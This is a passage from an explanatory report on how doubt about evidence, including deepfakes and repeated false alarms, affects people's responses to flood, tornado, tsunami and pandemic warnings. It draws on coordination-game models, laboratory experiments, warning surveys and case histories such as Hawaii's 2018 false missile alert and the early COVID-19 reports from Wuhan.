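The cutoff is the same with many players, when acting pays θ − 1 plus the share of others who act. A player at the cutoff behaves as if half of the others would join her. Suppose instead that stories about deepfakes have convinced her that only 30 percent of her neighbors will believe the footage and join her. She should then act only if θ is above 0.7. This example goes beyond the model, in which players' beliefs about others come only from their private estimates. It suggests that joint action could fall even in a town where nobody distrusts evidence, if everyone thinks that everyone else does.

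Morris and Shin use the same reasoning to explain why markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce what everyone already knew. Each trader learns something about the economy from a public statement, and also learns what the other traders have just heard. Residents likewise learn from an official flood warning that a flood may be coming and that their neighbors have heard the same thing. When people doubt the warning, it becomes less useful for both purposes, because even a resident who accepts it can no longer count on her neighbors to act on it.

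This also makes public denials more useful to a liar. If a dam's owner announces that the footage is fake, a resident may be sure he is lying but still wonder how many of her neighbors believe him. The denial can keep people at home without changing anyone's mind about the dam.

Worrying about what others believe can also make doubt less protective. A depositor who hears a false rumor that her bank is failing might recognize that it is false. But if she expects other depositors to believe it, she should still withdraw her money, because enough withdrawals can bring down a healthy bank. Her skepticism protects her only if other depositors share it and she knows they do.

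*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) adds a regime that wants coordination to fail. In the model, citizens can overthrow the regime only if enough of them join an uprising, and none of them knows exactly how strong it is. The regime can use propaganda to look stronger than it is, and citizens take this into account when they interpret what they see.

More precise information can make a regime harder for citizens to overthrow. This happens when the number of signals stays fixed and each is precise enough, perhaps because people respond strongly to a clear signal, which gives the regime more reason to manipulate it. If citizens instead get more signals, and manipulating them costs more as a result, the regime becomes easier to overthrow. The only exception is when controlling information gets much cheaper at scale. Edmond's model predates today's image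 and video generators, which may have created that exception by making a thousand fakes cost little more than one.

*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) goes further by letting the regime's defender, who wants coordination to collapse, commit in advance to any information policy. It applies the same framework to currency attacks and bank runs. These are theoretical results about rational players, and they don't show how often real governments or companies succeed with such tactics.

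### Games with an uncertain catastrophe

Experiments on collective action come closest to testing this by observing what people do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to play in groups of ten. Each student got €31 and could spend €11 of it on poker chips for a common pool. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each group member received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but everyone in the group lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. Before buying chips, each student made a nonbinding proposal for a group target and a nonbinding pledge of an individual amount.

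In one version the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. If everyone bought 15, each would leave with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In another version they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided the catastrophe.

Groups did far worse when they knew only that the threshold lay somewhere from 100 to 200 chips. The average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77, even though students proposed higher targets. Nine of the ten groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The tenth reduced the chance of catastrophe to 93 percent but also lost. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each student would have been guaranteed €30.

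The price of the last chip explains why they didn't. A student who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, so she gains €0.95. If the threshold could be any of about 100 values, her chip reduces the risk of a €15 loss by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. If the uncertain range is 10 chips wide, the same chip is worth €1.50 and she should buy it. She breaks even when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

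In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested that prediction with five ranges, each played by ten groups.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
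| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory put the limit. The other six groups in the second row also had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups, which would leave 300 new participants.)

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people at an Australian university play in groups of six over ten rounds, so that they could see what the others had contributed. Groups that knew the threshold had, on average, a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 percent for groups that didn't.

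Some of the uncertain groups got a surprise warning halfway through. A vague warning, which narrowed the range of possible thresholds from $0–$240 to $84–$156, left them at 38 percent. A precise warning, which narrowed it to $108–$132, raised the figure to 61 percent. That gain was not statistically significant, although the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. A warning can therefore revive cooperation in an uncertain group, but probably only if it is specific.

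*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same researchers, tested a harder case with 750 people online. With an average threshold of 100 tokens, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. With an average of 150, 64 percent of groups reached 150 tokens when they knew the threshold, compared with 28 percent when they didn't. Some groups that had been aiming for about 100 tokens learned halfway through that the threshold was closer to 150. They contributed much more from then on, but only 28 to 36 percent of them reached 150. The effect of uncertainty evidently depends on how much the group has to give up, and a warning can come too late even if people believe it and act on it.

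These experiments measured behavior with money at stake, which few studies of deepfakes do. But the researchers varied uncertainty about a threshold, not distrust of a source. All the players trusted the experimenter and knew that a catastrophe would follow if the group fell short. People who doubt a video of a failing dam, by contrast, aren't sure there is any danger.

That kind of doubt is arguably closer to uncertainty about the size of the loss, which did not harm cooperation in the 2012 experiment. Suppose the students had known the threshold but all thought there was only a probability p that the €15 loss was real. A student who withholds her 15 chips while everyone else contributes saves €6 and gives up €0.75, a net gain of €5.25. She should still contribute if her expected loss from withholding, €15 times p, is larger than that gain, which it is when p is above 35 percent. By this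 calculation, cooperation could survive at the 77 percent belief that two independent sources produce, but not at the 15 percent that one doubtful clip produces. The experiment did not test this, since the loss was never below €10.

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on p. People who distrust a source often can't say how likely it is to be wrong, and they may disagree with their neighbors about it. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* includes the nearest laboratory equivalent, a version in which players didn't even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Uncertainty was especially harmful in that version. Groups did better when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

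### When doubting the crowd helps

In all these games, people need others to act with them. In other situations, people only use others' choices as evidence. A driver who sees cars turning around may conclude that the road ahead has flooded, but her own decision would work just as well if nobody else turned. In such cases, doubting other people can protect the group.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of research on how people learn by watching one another. Such learning can combine people's information efficiently, but it can also lead to bad decisions and fragile mass behavior. In an *information cascade*, people follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests, so later people learn nothing new from watching them.

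In the standard model, people decide one after another whether a danger is real. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. If the first two people both flee, the third should conclude that both had clues pointing to danger. Those two clues outweigh her own, so she flees even if her clue suggests safety. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people may flee because of the first two clues.

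If people rely on their own clue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade starts as soon as one choice leads by two. The cascade settles on the wrong choice about 15.5 percent of the time, however large the crowd. If a hundred people pooled their clues instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

If everyone is a little more skeptical of the crowd and follows it only when one choice leads by three, the share of wrong cascades falls to about 7 percent. A skeptic who trusts her own clue over a lead of two will be wrong 70 percent of the time, but her choice gives everyone after her new information. The cascade also takes longer to form, about six decisions on average instead of between three and four, so in a fast emergency the extra accuracy may come too late.

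The skeptics in this example discount other people's choices when those may be copies, but keep full confidence in their own observations. Someone who received the WhatsApp kidnapping rumor from twenty relatives would have done well to reason this way, since all twenty messages might have come from one video. A person who also distrusted his own observations would gain nothing.

Cascades can also lead people to do nothing. If the first two families ignore a siren, the third may assume they have a good reason and stay home as well. Doubting the crowd would then make people more likely to respond to a true warning.

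### Where doubt should do the most harm

Under these models, doubt does the most harm when a response is expensive, needs many people and has to happen quickly. An evacuation over a single bridge meets all three conditions if drivers have to leave in an orderly sequence. Filling a bathtub before a storm meets none of them, and a resident who thinks the warning has only a 15 percent chance of being true should still do it.

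Comparing easy and burdensome precautions also helps to distinguish careful doubt from the other kinds. If people are weighing the evidence, more fakes should reduce burdensome precautions first and leave easy ones almost unchanged. People with reality apathy have stopped weighing evidence and would give up both. A fall in easy precautions after a wave of fakes would therefore be better evidence of paralysis than a fall in evacuations, which might only mean that people had correctly lowered their estimate of the danger.

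When people have to act together, what they think their neighbors believe should predict their behavior, even among those who have the same view of the danger. To test this, researchers would have to ask people both how they see the danger and how they think their neighbors see it. The gap between belief and action should be largest where people heard the warning privately.

Doubt probably protects people best when a false warning urges an expensive action that can be delayed, such as selling a house because of a rumored chemical leak. It probably protects them least when a few believers are enough to cause harm, or when people who know the warning is false still have to worry about what believers will do, as in a bank run.

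## Public response to natural hazard warnings

According to an article in Nautilus, the World Meteorological Organization credits early warnings and better disaster management for a threefold fall in deaths from weather-related disasters. Hazard researchers have spent decades studying how people respond to warnings of floods, hurricanes and tornadoes. Some of their studies measure real behavior, which research on synthetic media almost never does. But most of this work predates realistic fakes, so it shows how people handle true warnings and honest mistakes, and we have to infer what fakes would change.

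### Checking before leaving

People who receive a warning usually try to confirm it before they do much else. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes a sequence in which people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it applies to them and decide what to do, looking for confirmation along the way. A woman who gets a flood alert may turn on the television, call her sister and go to look at the river even if she trusts the alert.

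In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) describe how people decide what to do about a hazard. A person starts with what she can see or hear of the hazard, what other people are doing, and any warnings she has received. From these she forms a view of the threat, her options for responding, and the people informing her. If she is unsure at any stage, she looks for more information before going on. Panic is rare, and Lindell and Perry think poor information causes more bad responses than poor reasoning does.

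An ambiguous warning can keep people looking for information and deliberating until it is too late to act. Conflicting messages also lead people to look for more information. How much this matters depends on the hazard. A tornado's funnel cloud and roar confirm the danger for anyone close enough to notice them. Some toxic chemicals can't be seen or smelled, so residents near a leak depend entirely on what others tell them. Fake messages could therefore do more harm during a chemical leak than during a tornado.

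Synthetic media could increase the time people take to confirm a warning, even when they think it is probably true. Suppose each attempt to confirm an evacuation order takes a resident four minutes. If half of her attempts give her a clear answer, she needs eight minutes on average. If fakes, and arguments about fakes, reduce that to one attempt in five, she needs twenty. With a twenty-minute deadline, about 3 percent of residents in the first case would still be looking for confirmation when time ran out, compared with 33 percent in the second.

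Someone who disbelieves an evacuation order stops looking for information and stays home. Giving her information faster won't help unless it comes from a source she trusts. A survey about belief would identify her, but not a neighbor who believed the order and was still checking the details when the water arrived.

Social media used to look like a solution to this problem. Mileti told Government Technology that "people still need to hear, believe and confirm information" and that social media speeds this up. It probably still does when a feed contains many genuine local reports. Agencies also repeat their warnings, and older emergency research suggests that people come to believe repeated information even if they didn't trust the source at first. Repetition should therefore make a county's evacuation order more believable, but it would also make a widely copied fake more believable.

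### What repeated false alarms do

Research on the "cry wolf" effect, the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, is the closest thing to a long-run test of the paralysis hypothesis. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984), largely through laboratory experiments in which he announced a threat and then canceled it. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a UCL Warning Research Centre briefing note that cites the book, reports that warnings become less effective at prompting early action when a hazard has a high share of false alarms.

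Tornado warnings are a good test because about three-quarters of those the US National Weather Service issues are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the *false alarm ratio*, which differs from the false-alarm rate in signal detection. Under the cost-loss rule, a warning that is usually wrong can still be worth heeding, since going down to the basement takes only a few minutes.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analyzed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

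These effects are large, and casualties matter more than people's opinions of warnings. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded. They inferred a weaker response from the casualties, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous in some way that their model missed. Their estimates also suggest that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties just by changing its warning threshold. If it warned more readily, it would detect more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit.

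One possible explanation is that errors reduce trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found support for this in a large regional survey. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Their impressions of the system's accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes they had experienced. However, the survey measured stated intentions, and the errors it covered included tornadoes that came without a warning as well as false alarms.

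Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. They compared respondents' reported actions with their county's false alarm ratio over three years. For each additional ten percentage points in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, which would reduce a 50 percent chance of acting to 45 percent. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

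People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to look for information or protect their property, which looks more like disengagement than a longer search. But the difference between people with and without a household emergency plan was as large as the difference expected from a 38-point change in the false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues believed they had the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

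One reason for caution is that people did not know how accurate their warnings were. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the real ratio was above 50 percent in most areas. These ratings did not predict what people did. False alarms seem somewhat unlikely to change people's behavior if people don't notice them, but perhaps residents remember going to the basement for nothing and don't think of it as a false alarm.

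In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) got different results from four online surveys of about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. Their participants also underestimated the false alarm ratio, putting it at 39 percent on average when the real average for their counties was about 87 percent. The real ratio did not significantly predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. Participants who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8 percent higher for every ten-point increase in their estimate.

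That last result probably doesn't mean that false alarms make people more careful, since someone who follows the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and be quicker to take shelter. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, and by a larger margin (15 to 18 percent for every ten points).

The surveys also asked how false alarms affect people's response to the next warning.

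| After a false alarm, "I am more likely to..." | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Listen to future warnings and follow directions | 57.9% |
| Seek more information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| Prepare for the next tornado warning | 49.5% |
| Second-guess future warnings | 38.3% |

Many people evidently agreed with statements that seem to conflict. Someone might well intend both to take the next warning seriously and to check it first. If so, the main harm from a false alarm would be a delayed response to later warnings, which matters a great deal when a tornado is minutes away. But these are people's predictions about themselves, and about 31 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

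Lim and colleagues also asked people who had not acted on a past warning to choose their reasons. The most common, given by 1,341 people, was that they hadn't thought the storm was a threat. 443 people said that no one else was taking action. Only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate, so a campaign to make alerts more believable would not have addressed most people's reasons for not acting.

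The two surveys that compared real false alarm ratios with reported behavior conflict, more likely because the ratios in Lim and colleagues' survey were unreliable than because their sample was too small. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that their data rule out a drop of more than about 6 percent in the odds of protective action for every ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio, whereas Trainor and colleagues estimated a drop of 18 percent. But the counties of Lim's participants averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, and about 30 percent of participants lived where every warning had been a false alarm. Ratios based on so few warnings vary a lot by chance, which could hide a real effect. Another difference is that Trainor and colleagues asked people while their memories were fresh.

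Based on the casualty data and Trainor's survey, false alarms probably make people less likely to respond to later tornado warnings, but the size of this cry wolf effect is uncertain. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no such effect.

### Official mistakes and strangers' fakes

A wave of fake storm videos is a different kind of error from a rise in the false alarm ratio. When the Weather Service issues a false tornado warning, there is usually a dangerous storm nearby, so the warning still carries some information, whereas a fake video can appear on a clear day. The Weather Service is also a single source with a record, so people can learn how often it is right, and fake storms on anonymous accounts are not evidence about that record.

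People also care about why a warning was wrong. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 percent of respondents described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true. Another 35 percent described a warning without just cause, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. Lim and colleagues found that when a tornado warning turned out to be false, relief and gratitude rose most, while anger did not change significantly. People probably would not feel grateful if they thought the threat had been made up.

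This distinction disappears if people can't tell who sent the warning. People would blame the Weather Service for a convincing fake sent in its name, at least until the agency managed to disown it. Some official errors are harmless because they are absurd, like the three alerts reported in Nautilus that the killer doll Chucky was on the loose. Recipients would have no such clue that a flood order in the county's usual wording was fake.

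Hawaii's false missile alert of January 13, 2018, shows how people respond to a terrifying official warning. It reached them through the phone system that also carries flood and tsunami warnings. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state displayed a message that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency posted a denial on social media about 13 minutes later but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

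Some people acted immediately. Students ran for campus buildings, families sheltered in bathrooms and garages, and one video showed children climbing down into a storm drain. Others tried to find out whether the alert was real. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later sorted thousands of tweets about the alert by theme. Major themes in the first 38 minutes included trying to check whether the alert was genuine, fear, and passing on the warning. Mistrust of the authorities appeared after the correction.

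The people who waited for confirmation avoided a frightening scramble, as the protection hypothesis predicts. But officials had told residents to expect only about 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and a missile's arrival, so if the missile had been real, confirmation would have come at about the time it landed. Tweets show that people look for confirmation of an official alert even when they have almost no time to do so, though we can't use them to count how many people sheltered, since those who did may not have been posting.

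### The Pacific tsunami alert of July 2025

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) reports that AI-generated videos of tsunamis filled social media within minutes. Some seemed to show a wall of water swallowing a coastline, filmed from an airplane window. Many got millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also wrongly told users that the alerts had been canceled.

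The videos and the chatbot's error would have pushed people in opposite directions. A resident of a warned area who believed a fake video of a giant wave might have left sooner, which was the right decision even though the evidence was false. The same video could have frightened people outside the warned area onto roads that evacuees needed. Someone who recognized the video as fake might have started to question the alert, as the paralysis hypothesis predicts.

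The false cancellation seems more dangerous. A person who asks a chatbot whether a warning is still in force is acting as Lindell and Perry would expect, and a wrong "no" can end her search as easily as a correct one. It is also the answer she would like to hear. Since real warnings do end, she has less reason to doubt it than to doubt a video of a hundred-foot wave.

Two online experiments with 599 residents of China suggest that people might not simply believe a chatbot that says an alert has been cancelled. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports that participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and that trust and the intention to take protective action rose further when both sources agreed. When the sources disagreed, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people responded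 the same way to a chatbot, someone who saw an official alert and was told by a chatbot that it had been cancelled would stay away from the beach. But the experiments measured intentions, and people may treat an AI that issues warnings differently from a chatbot they consult every day.

The limited evidence on evacuation does not suggest mass paralysis. Japanese authorities advised nearly two million people to leave, and news reports described jammed roads in Honolulu as people moved away from the coast. Those reports don't establish how many people stayed behind or why. Honolulu had almost six hours between the earthquake and the first waves, so someone could have spent an hour sorting real reports from fakes and still reached high ground. A tsunami that began just offshore would not leave that much time.

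Beaty argues that people who know about deepfakes hesitate when a genuine warning comes, and that some die as a result. That may be right, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no example of this happening. The tornado studies measured how people responded to warnings but did not look at fakes. The deepfake experiments did not involve a real hazard, so none of this research shows that synthetic media reduced a real evacuation. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who received the same warning but saw different amounts of fake material, and record who left and when.

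The fake videos could also make people respond less to later warnings. The highest waves measured in Hawaii and Japan were under two meters, which is dangerous but looks nothing like the videos. Many people in Trainor's survey thought of a false alarm as any event that didn't happen as predicted. If the fakes lead people to expect a much larger wave, they may remember an accurate warning of a smaller one as a false alarm. Nobody seems to have tested this.

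### Invented storms

Fake warnings also circulate when there is no emergency. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact-check from September 18, describes a series of Facebook posts with AI-generated weather maps, each aimed at one US state. One map showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana, and another warned of a storm named the "Texas Express". The posts follow a formula in which only the names of the state and its main cities change. They warn of flash floods, fallen trees and power cuts, but never say when the storm will arrive or mention its effects on neighboring states.

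A post that warns of a storm without giving a date stays alarming for as long as it circulates. It may also be harder for people to learn from, because they cannot tell when the storm has failed to arrive. A tornado warning expires, so a resident can tell that nothing happened, but someone could see dozens of undated storm posts without realizing that they were false.

A reader who believes one of these false weather posts probably loses little. The posts recommend charging devices, securing outdoor furniture and checking local weather updates. These are easy precautions, and the updates could correct the post. General distrust therefore offers little protection here. The larger risk is that people get used to scrolling past weather maps, including real ones. Lead Stories documents the posts but does not measure how readers responded, so this risk is still hypothetical.

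### Sorting posts during a disaster

Bittle (2026), in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, reports that rumors and conspiracy theories are spreading too fast for emergency managers to keep up with, and that this is slowing disaster relief. Ignoring social media would be a poor solution, because responders have used it to save people. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, messages that gave locations helped search and rescue teams, and during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, stranded Texans posted their addresses. However, a fake post with a plausible address could send rescuers to an empty house.

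Agencies could use software that detects AI-generated posts to decide which posts to distrust. Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested such software in *CrisisFake*, using 12,000 texts made up of 3,000 real posts from nine disasters and three new versions of each. For the first version, a language model corrected only the original's spelling and grammar. For the second, a model wrote a new post from the same facts. The third was a more emotional rewrite of that AI post. The detectors had to classify the original and corrected posts as human-written and the other two as AI-generated.

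Most of the detectors did no better than guessing. Across fourteen setups, the area under the curve ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, where 0.5 means guessing. When Zhou and Zhan set the detectors to raise few false accusations, the best one caught only 3.6 percent of the AI posts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts in a flood are AI-generated, and this detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would catch 18 AI posts and miss 482, while flagging 95 posts by real people.

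Training one detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but much of the improvement seems to have come from superficial clues. A simple program that looked only at seven features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length, scored 0.784 at telling original human posts from factual AI ones. On a comparable test, the trained detector's score fell from 0.733 to 0.594 after the researchers removed the style differences they had identified. Someone who wanted to fool the detector could copy the style of real posts. The AI posts in the study came from a fairly small model, and current models can probably imitate people better.

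Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a post is true. Zhou and Zhan point out that a person can post a false rumor without AI, while someone trapped by a flood may use a language model to translate a real call for help. An agency that rejected every AI-assisted post would ignore that call. They recommend looking for corroboration instead. For a rescue request, that might be a second caller from the same street or a sensor showing that the street is flooded.

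Fake images may be no easier to detect than fake text. anlen and Wojciak (2026) argue in *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* that developers built image detectors mainly to catch fake people, which leaves a gap when the fake shows a burning hillside or a flooded street. CrisisFake covers only text, so it can't measure that gap. The study also didn't observe emergency workers, who may be better than the software at noticing that a post doesn't fit what they already know.

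### AI images in climate appeals

Some organizations now openly use synthetic disaster images to persuade people that a real danger is coming. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) tested such images in three experiments with 2,580 American adults. Participants read an appeal for climate action with or without an AI-generated picture of a disaster, such as a flooded city. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to make personal sacrifices such as paying more for gasoline.

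In the first two experiments, realistic images did not significantly change willingness compared with text alone. The images made people more afraid and sad, which was associated with greater willingness, but they also made people feel pressured, which was associated with less, and the two reactions roughly canceled out.

The third experiment, with 1,494 people, looked at whether participants thought the image was real. The table shows their average willingness.

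| What participants saw | Average willingness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Unlabeled AI image, believed to be a photo | 4.9 |
| Unlabeled AI image, suspected to be AI or unsure | 4.3 |
| AI image with a label saying so | 4.6 |

Suspicious participants were more than half a point less willing, but Bünzli and Eppler did not randomly assign suspicion, so prior attitudes to climate campaigns may explain the gap. The newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues has the same problem. A fairer comparison includes everyone who saw the unlabeled image, whether or not they were suspicious. Only 148 of them took it for a photo, so if the three randomly assigned groups were about the same size, the unlabeled-image group's average willingness was about 4.5. That is about 0.3 points below the text-only group, and prior attitudes are unlikely to explain the difference. The unlabeled image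 therefore probably lowered willingness in this experiment, although the first two experiments found no such drop and it is unclear how much of this one came from suspicion.

Suspicion and labels were also associated with lower trust in the sender. In an experiment with 1,171 people, Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, similarly found that AI-generated news images lowered trust in the news organization compared with real photos, regardless of how the organization disclosed them. People reacted more favorably when the outlet said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money.

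Bünzli and Eppler measured only what people said they would do, and supporting a gasoline tax differs greatly from leaving home before a flood. Their participants rated the risks of climate change as high whichever version they saw. Those who were suspicious mostly accepted the danger too, but were less willing to make sacrifices. An emergency agency that illustrated a true flood forecast with an AI-generated picture might have the same problem if residents believed the forecast but resented the agency for trying to scare them.

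## Pandemic alerts

People who doubt a flood warning can often go and look at the river, but most people cannot check for a new infectious disease themselves. Few ever meet one of the first patients, who seem to have ordinary pneumonia or malaria. The public therefore depends on doctors, laboratories and officials to notice the outbreak. Distrust can do damage first if officials doubt the early reports, and again later if the public doubts the officials.

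### From a rumor to an international emergency

The first sign of an outbreak is often informal, such as a doctor's message to a friend or a story in a local newspaper. At ProMED, an online service that started in 1994, disease experts pick out such reports, comment on them and send them to subscribers. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads a larger system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which uses software to collect possible signals. According to Radio Generation, a Kenyan outlet, EIOS processes websites, social media and transcribed radio broadcasts. EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reports that more than 110 countries use it.

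People still have to decide which signals matter. In Ghana, according to the EIOS Newsletter, staff from health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies scan the media and verify what they find. If a signal looks serious, the International Health Regulations set out what governments and WHO must do next.

| Step | Who takes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a report of an urgent event | National health authorities | 48 hours |
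| Notify WHO of a possible international emergency | The government | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Answer WHO's request to verify a report from another source | The government | 24 hours for a first reply and any available information |
| Declare an international emergency | WHO's director-general, after consulting a committee of experts | None |

WHO has to seek verification from the government concerned before it acts on an outside report. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough, but it can't send in inspectors uninvited. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, acknowledges that its warnings depend on countries sharing information promptly and openly.

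Governments amended the regulations in 2024 but kept these deadlines. The changes took effect on September 19, 2025, in most of the 196 countries that are parties to the regulations (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). They added a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, and needs a coordinated international response. Countries must now develop the capacity to address misinformation. The amendments gave WHO no new powers (South Centre, 2025), so a government that wants to hide an outbreak can still delay the process.

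### What fabricated reports would add

Since EIOS reads social media and news sites, anyone who can post a convincing story about a mystery illness can give its users more work. The harm depends on how busy they already are. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a day and normally receives 80. Another 20 fakes a day would use up its spare time but delay nothing. With 30 fakes a day, a backlog would grow by ten reports a day. After a month, a genuine report would join a queue of 300 and wait three days if the team took reports in order.

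Fakes would have much more trouble at the next stage, laboratory testing. Someone who fakes a video of a crowded hospital ward still has no blood sample that tests positive. Genetic sequencing makes deception even harder. When separate laboratories sequence a virus from different patients in one outbreak, they should get nearly identical genomes, with small differences that show how the cases are related. Someone could upload an invented genome to a database, but no patient's sample would match it. A good laboratory nearby would probably expose a fabricated outbreak within days.

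Laboratories help less with missed outbreaks, because someone must first suspect the disease and take a sample. The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of Congo declared on May 15, 2026, had already spread unnoticed for weeks (Kabumba and Adetayo, *As Ebola spreads in Congo*, 2026). A month after the declaration, tests for this type of Ebola were available in six places in the country (allAfrica, *'Some Question If Ebola Is Real'*, 2026).

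### Wuhan, December 30 to January 3

The first weeks of COVID-19 show each stage and several ways it can be delayed. On December 27, 2019, a hospital doctor in Wuhan, China, reported a few patients with unusual pneumonia to the local health authorities. Three days later Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at another hospital, received a laboratory report on one of her patients. It named the SARS coronavirus, which had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. She circled the virus's name and sent a picture of the report to a former classmate.

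The news soon reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Ai's hospital. In a private chat group, he told about 150 former classmates to warn their families because seven people from a seafood market had SARS. On the same day, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, ordering them to report cases and forbidding anyone to release information without permission. Photographs of the notices were online within hours.

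Late on December 30, US time, ProMED published a post about undiagnosed pneumonia in Wuhan and asked readers for more information. The post included a machine translation of a Chinese news story about one of the leaked notices. A reporter had phoned the health commission's hotline, and staff confirmed that the notice was real.

A photograph of an official notice was easy to fake in 2019 and is easier to fake now. But the reporter didn't have to judge the photograph, because he or she could check by calling the office that had supposedly issued the notice. The same check would work today, as long as the person who answers is honest.

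On December 31 the commission announced 27 cases and said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. WHO's China office noticed the statement on the commission's website, and EIOS picked up the ProMED post. According to WHO's timeline, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours.

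Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors. On January 3 they made Li sign a letter of reprimand that accused him of making false statements that disturbed public order. He later caught the virus and died on February 7.

Li's claim of seven SARS cases was strictly false, because the virus was a close relative of the one that causes SARS. But he was right that a dangerous infection was going around, which was what mattered to his classmates. On January 28, China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary suggesting that the country might have been better off if the public had believed the "rumor" and started wearing masks. After an investigation, the police withdrew the reprimand in March and apologized to Li's family.

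### Why the response took so long

Most of the delay had causes other than disbelief in a true warning.

| Period in 2020 | What happened | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| January 3 to 11 | Health authorities restricted publication about the virus, and a finished genome stayed private for six days | Suppression |
| January 5 to 17 | Wuhan reported no new cases for most of this time, while sick people kept arriving at hospitals | Strict rules for confirming cases, suppression, or both |
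| January 14 to 20 | Health officials discussed a grave threat in private before confirming publicly that the virus spread between people | Suppression and slow decisions |
| January 23 to 30 | WHO's expert committee was split, and WHO waited a week to declare an emergency | Doubt about how serious the evidence was |
| February | Many governments waited to see what would happen | Slow decisions after the warning |

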